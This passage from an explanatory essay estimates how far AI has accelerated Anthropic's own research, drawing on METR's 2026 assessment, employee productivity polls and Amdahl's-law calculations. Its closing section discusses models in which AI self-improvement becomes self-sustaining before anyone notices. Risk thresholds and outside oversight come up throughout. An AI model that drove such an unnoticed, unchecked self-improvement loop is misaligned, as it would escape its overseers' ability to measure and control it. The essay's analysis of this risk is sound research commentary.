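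Their rough estimate of the actual value of e is 9%. Over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to saying that Claude made them four times as productive. A 9% increase per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that factor of four. The engineers' figure is probably too high, so the true value of e may be lower. But e has also been rising, which an average over the whole period would hide. In a separate note, METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, presents the view of two of the paper's authors that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

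### Roughly twice as fast at Anthropic

On 22 September 2026, two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, and that the model was still far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. So while AI was producing hundreds of mathematical results, it had less than doubled the speed of AI development at one of the leading companies.

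A newer estimate is higher. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still directed the research and mostly used the models as assistants.

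The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's covers only the acceleration that AI caused, while the 1.9 figure includes every cause. For instance, if AI accounted for two-thirds of the extra speed, it would have made development 1.6 times as fast. The later estimate also includes unreleased models. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

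Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such reports can be badly wrong, but Amdahl's law helps compare them with the company's slower overall progress. The table assumes that AI caused all of the 1.9-fold acceleration and that benchmark scores fairly measure research speed.

| If AI makes the tasks it helps with this much faster | it must help with this share of the work | and the ceiling, if the share stays the same, is |
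|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 71% | 3.5 |
| 4 times | 63% | 2.7 |
| 12 times | 52% | 2.1 |

If the employees' figure is right, about half the work at Anthropic had therefore hardly sped up. This would put AI development near the bottom of the first table, far from the 99% that might apply to finding and checking proofs. But the share could change. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and no evidence of significant bottlenecks.

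In the same polls, the employees' estimate of their productivity had doubled in the few months since they were using Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is four index points better, productivity rose by 19% per point, which is above the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If it is ten points better, the rise was only 7% per point. Even the 19% figure would have to be lowered, because experiments also take time, so a company's total research effort rises by less than its employees' productivity.

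Outsiders cannot do much better than this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details could help other companies speed up. By contrast, anyone with a computer can check all 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof.

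METR and Anthropic also differ on when the warning signs appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has since passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

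A doubling of speed doesn't show whether the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a model that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration. Much depends on how long each cycle takes. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), capabilities can grow without limit in a finite time only if that interval shrinks rapidly towards zero. A system working on a proof can use a new lemma within seconds, but in AI research a better idea has to go through a training run before it produces a better researcher. Anthropic's last three internal models finished training roughly a month or two apart.
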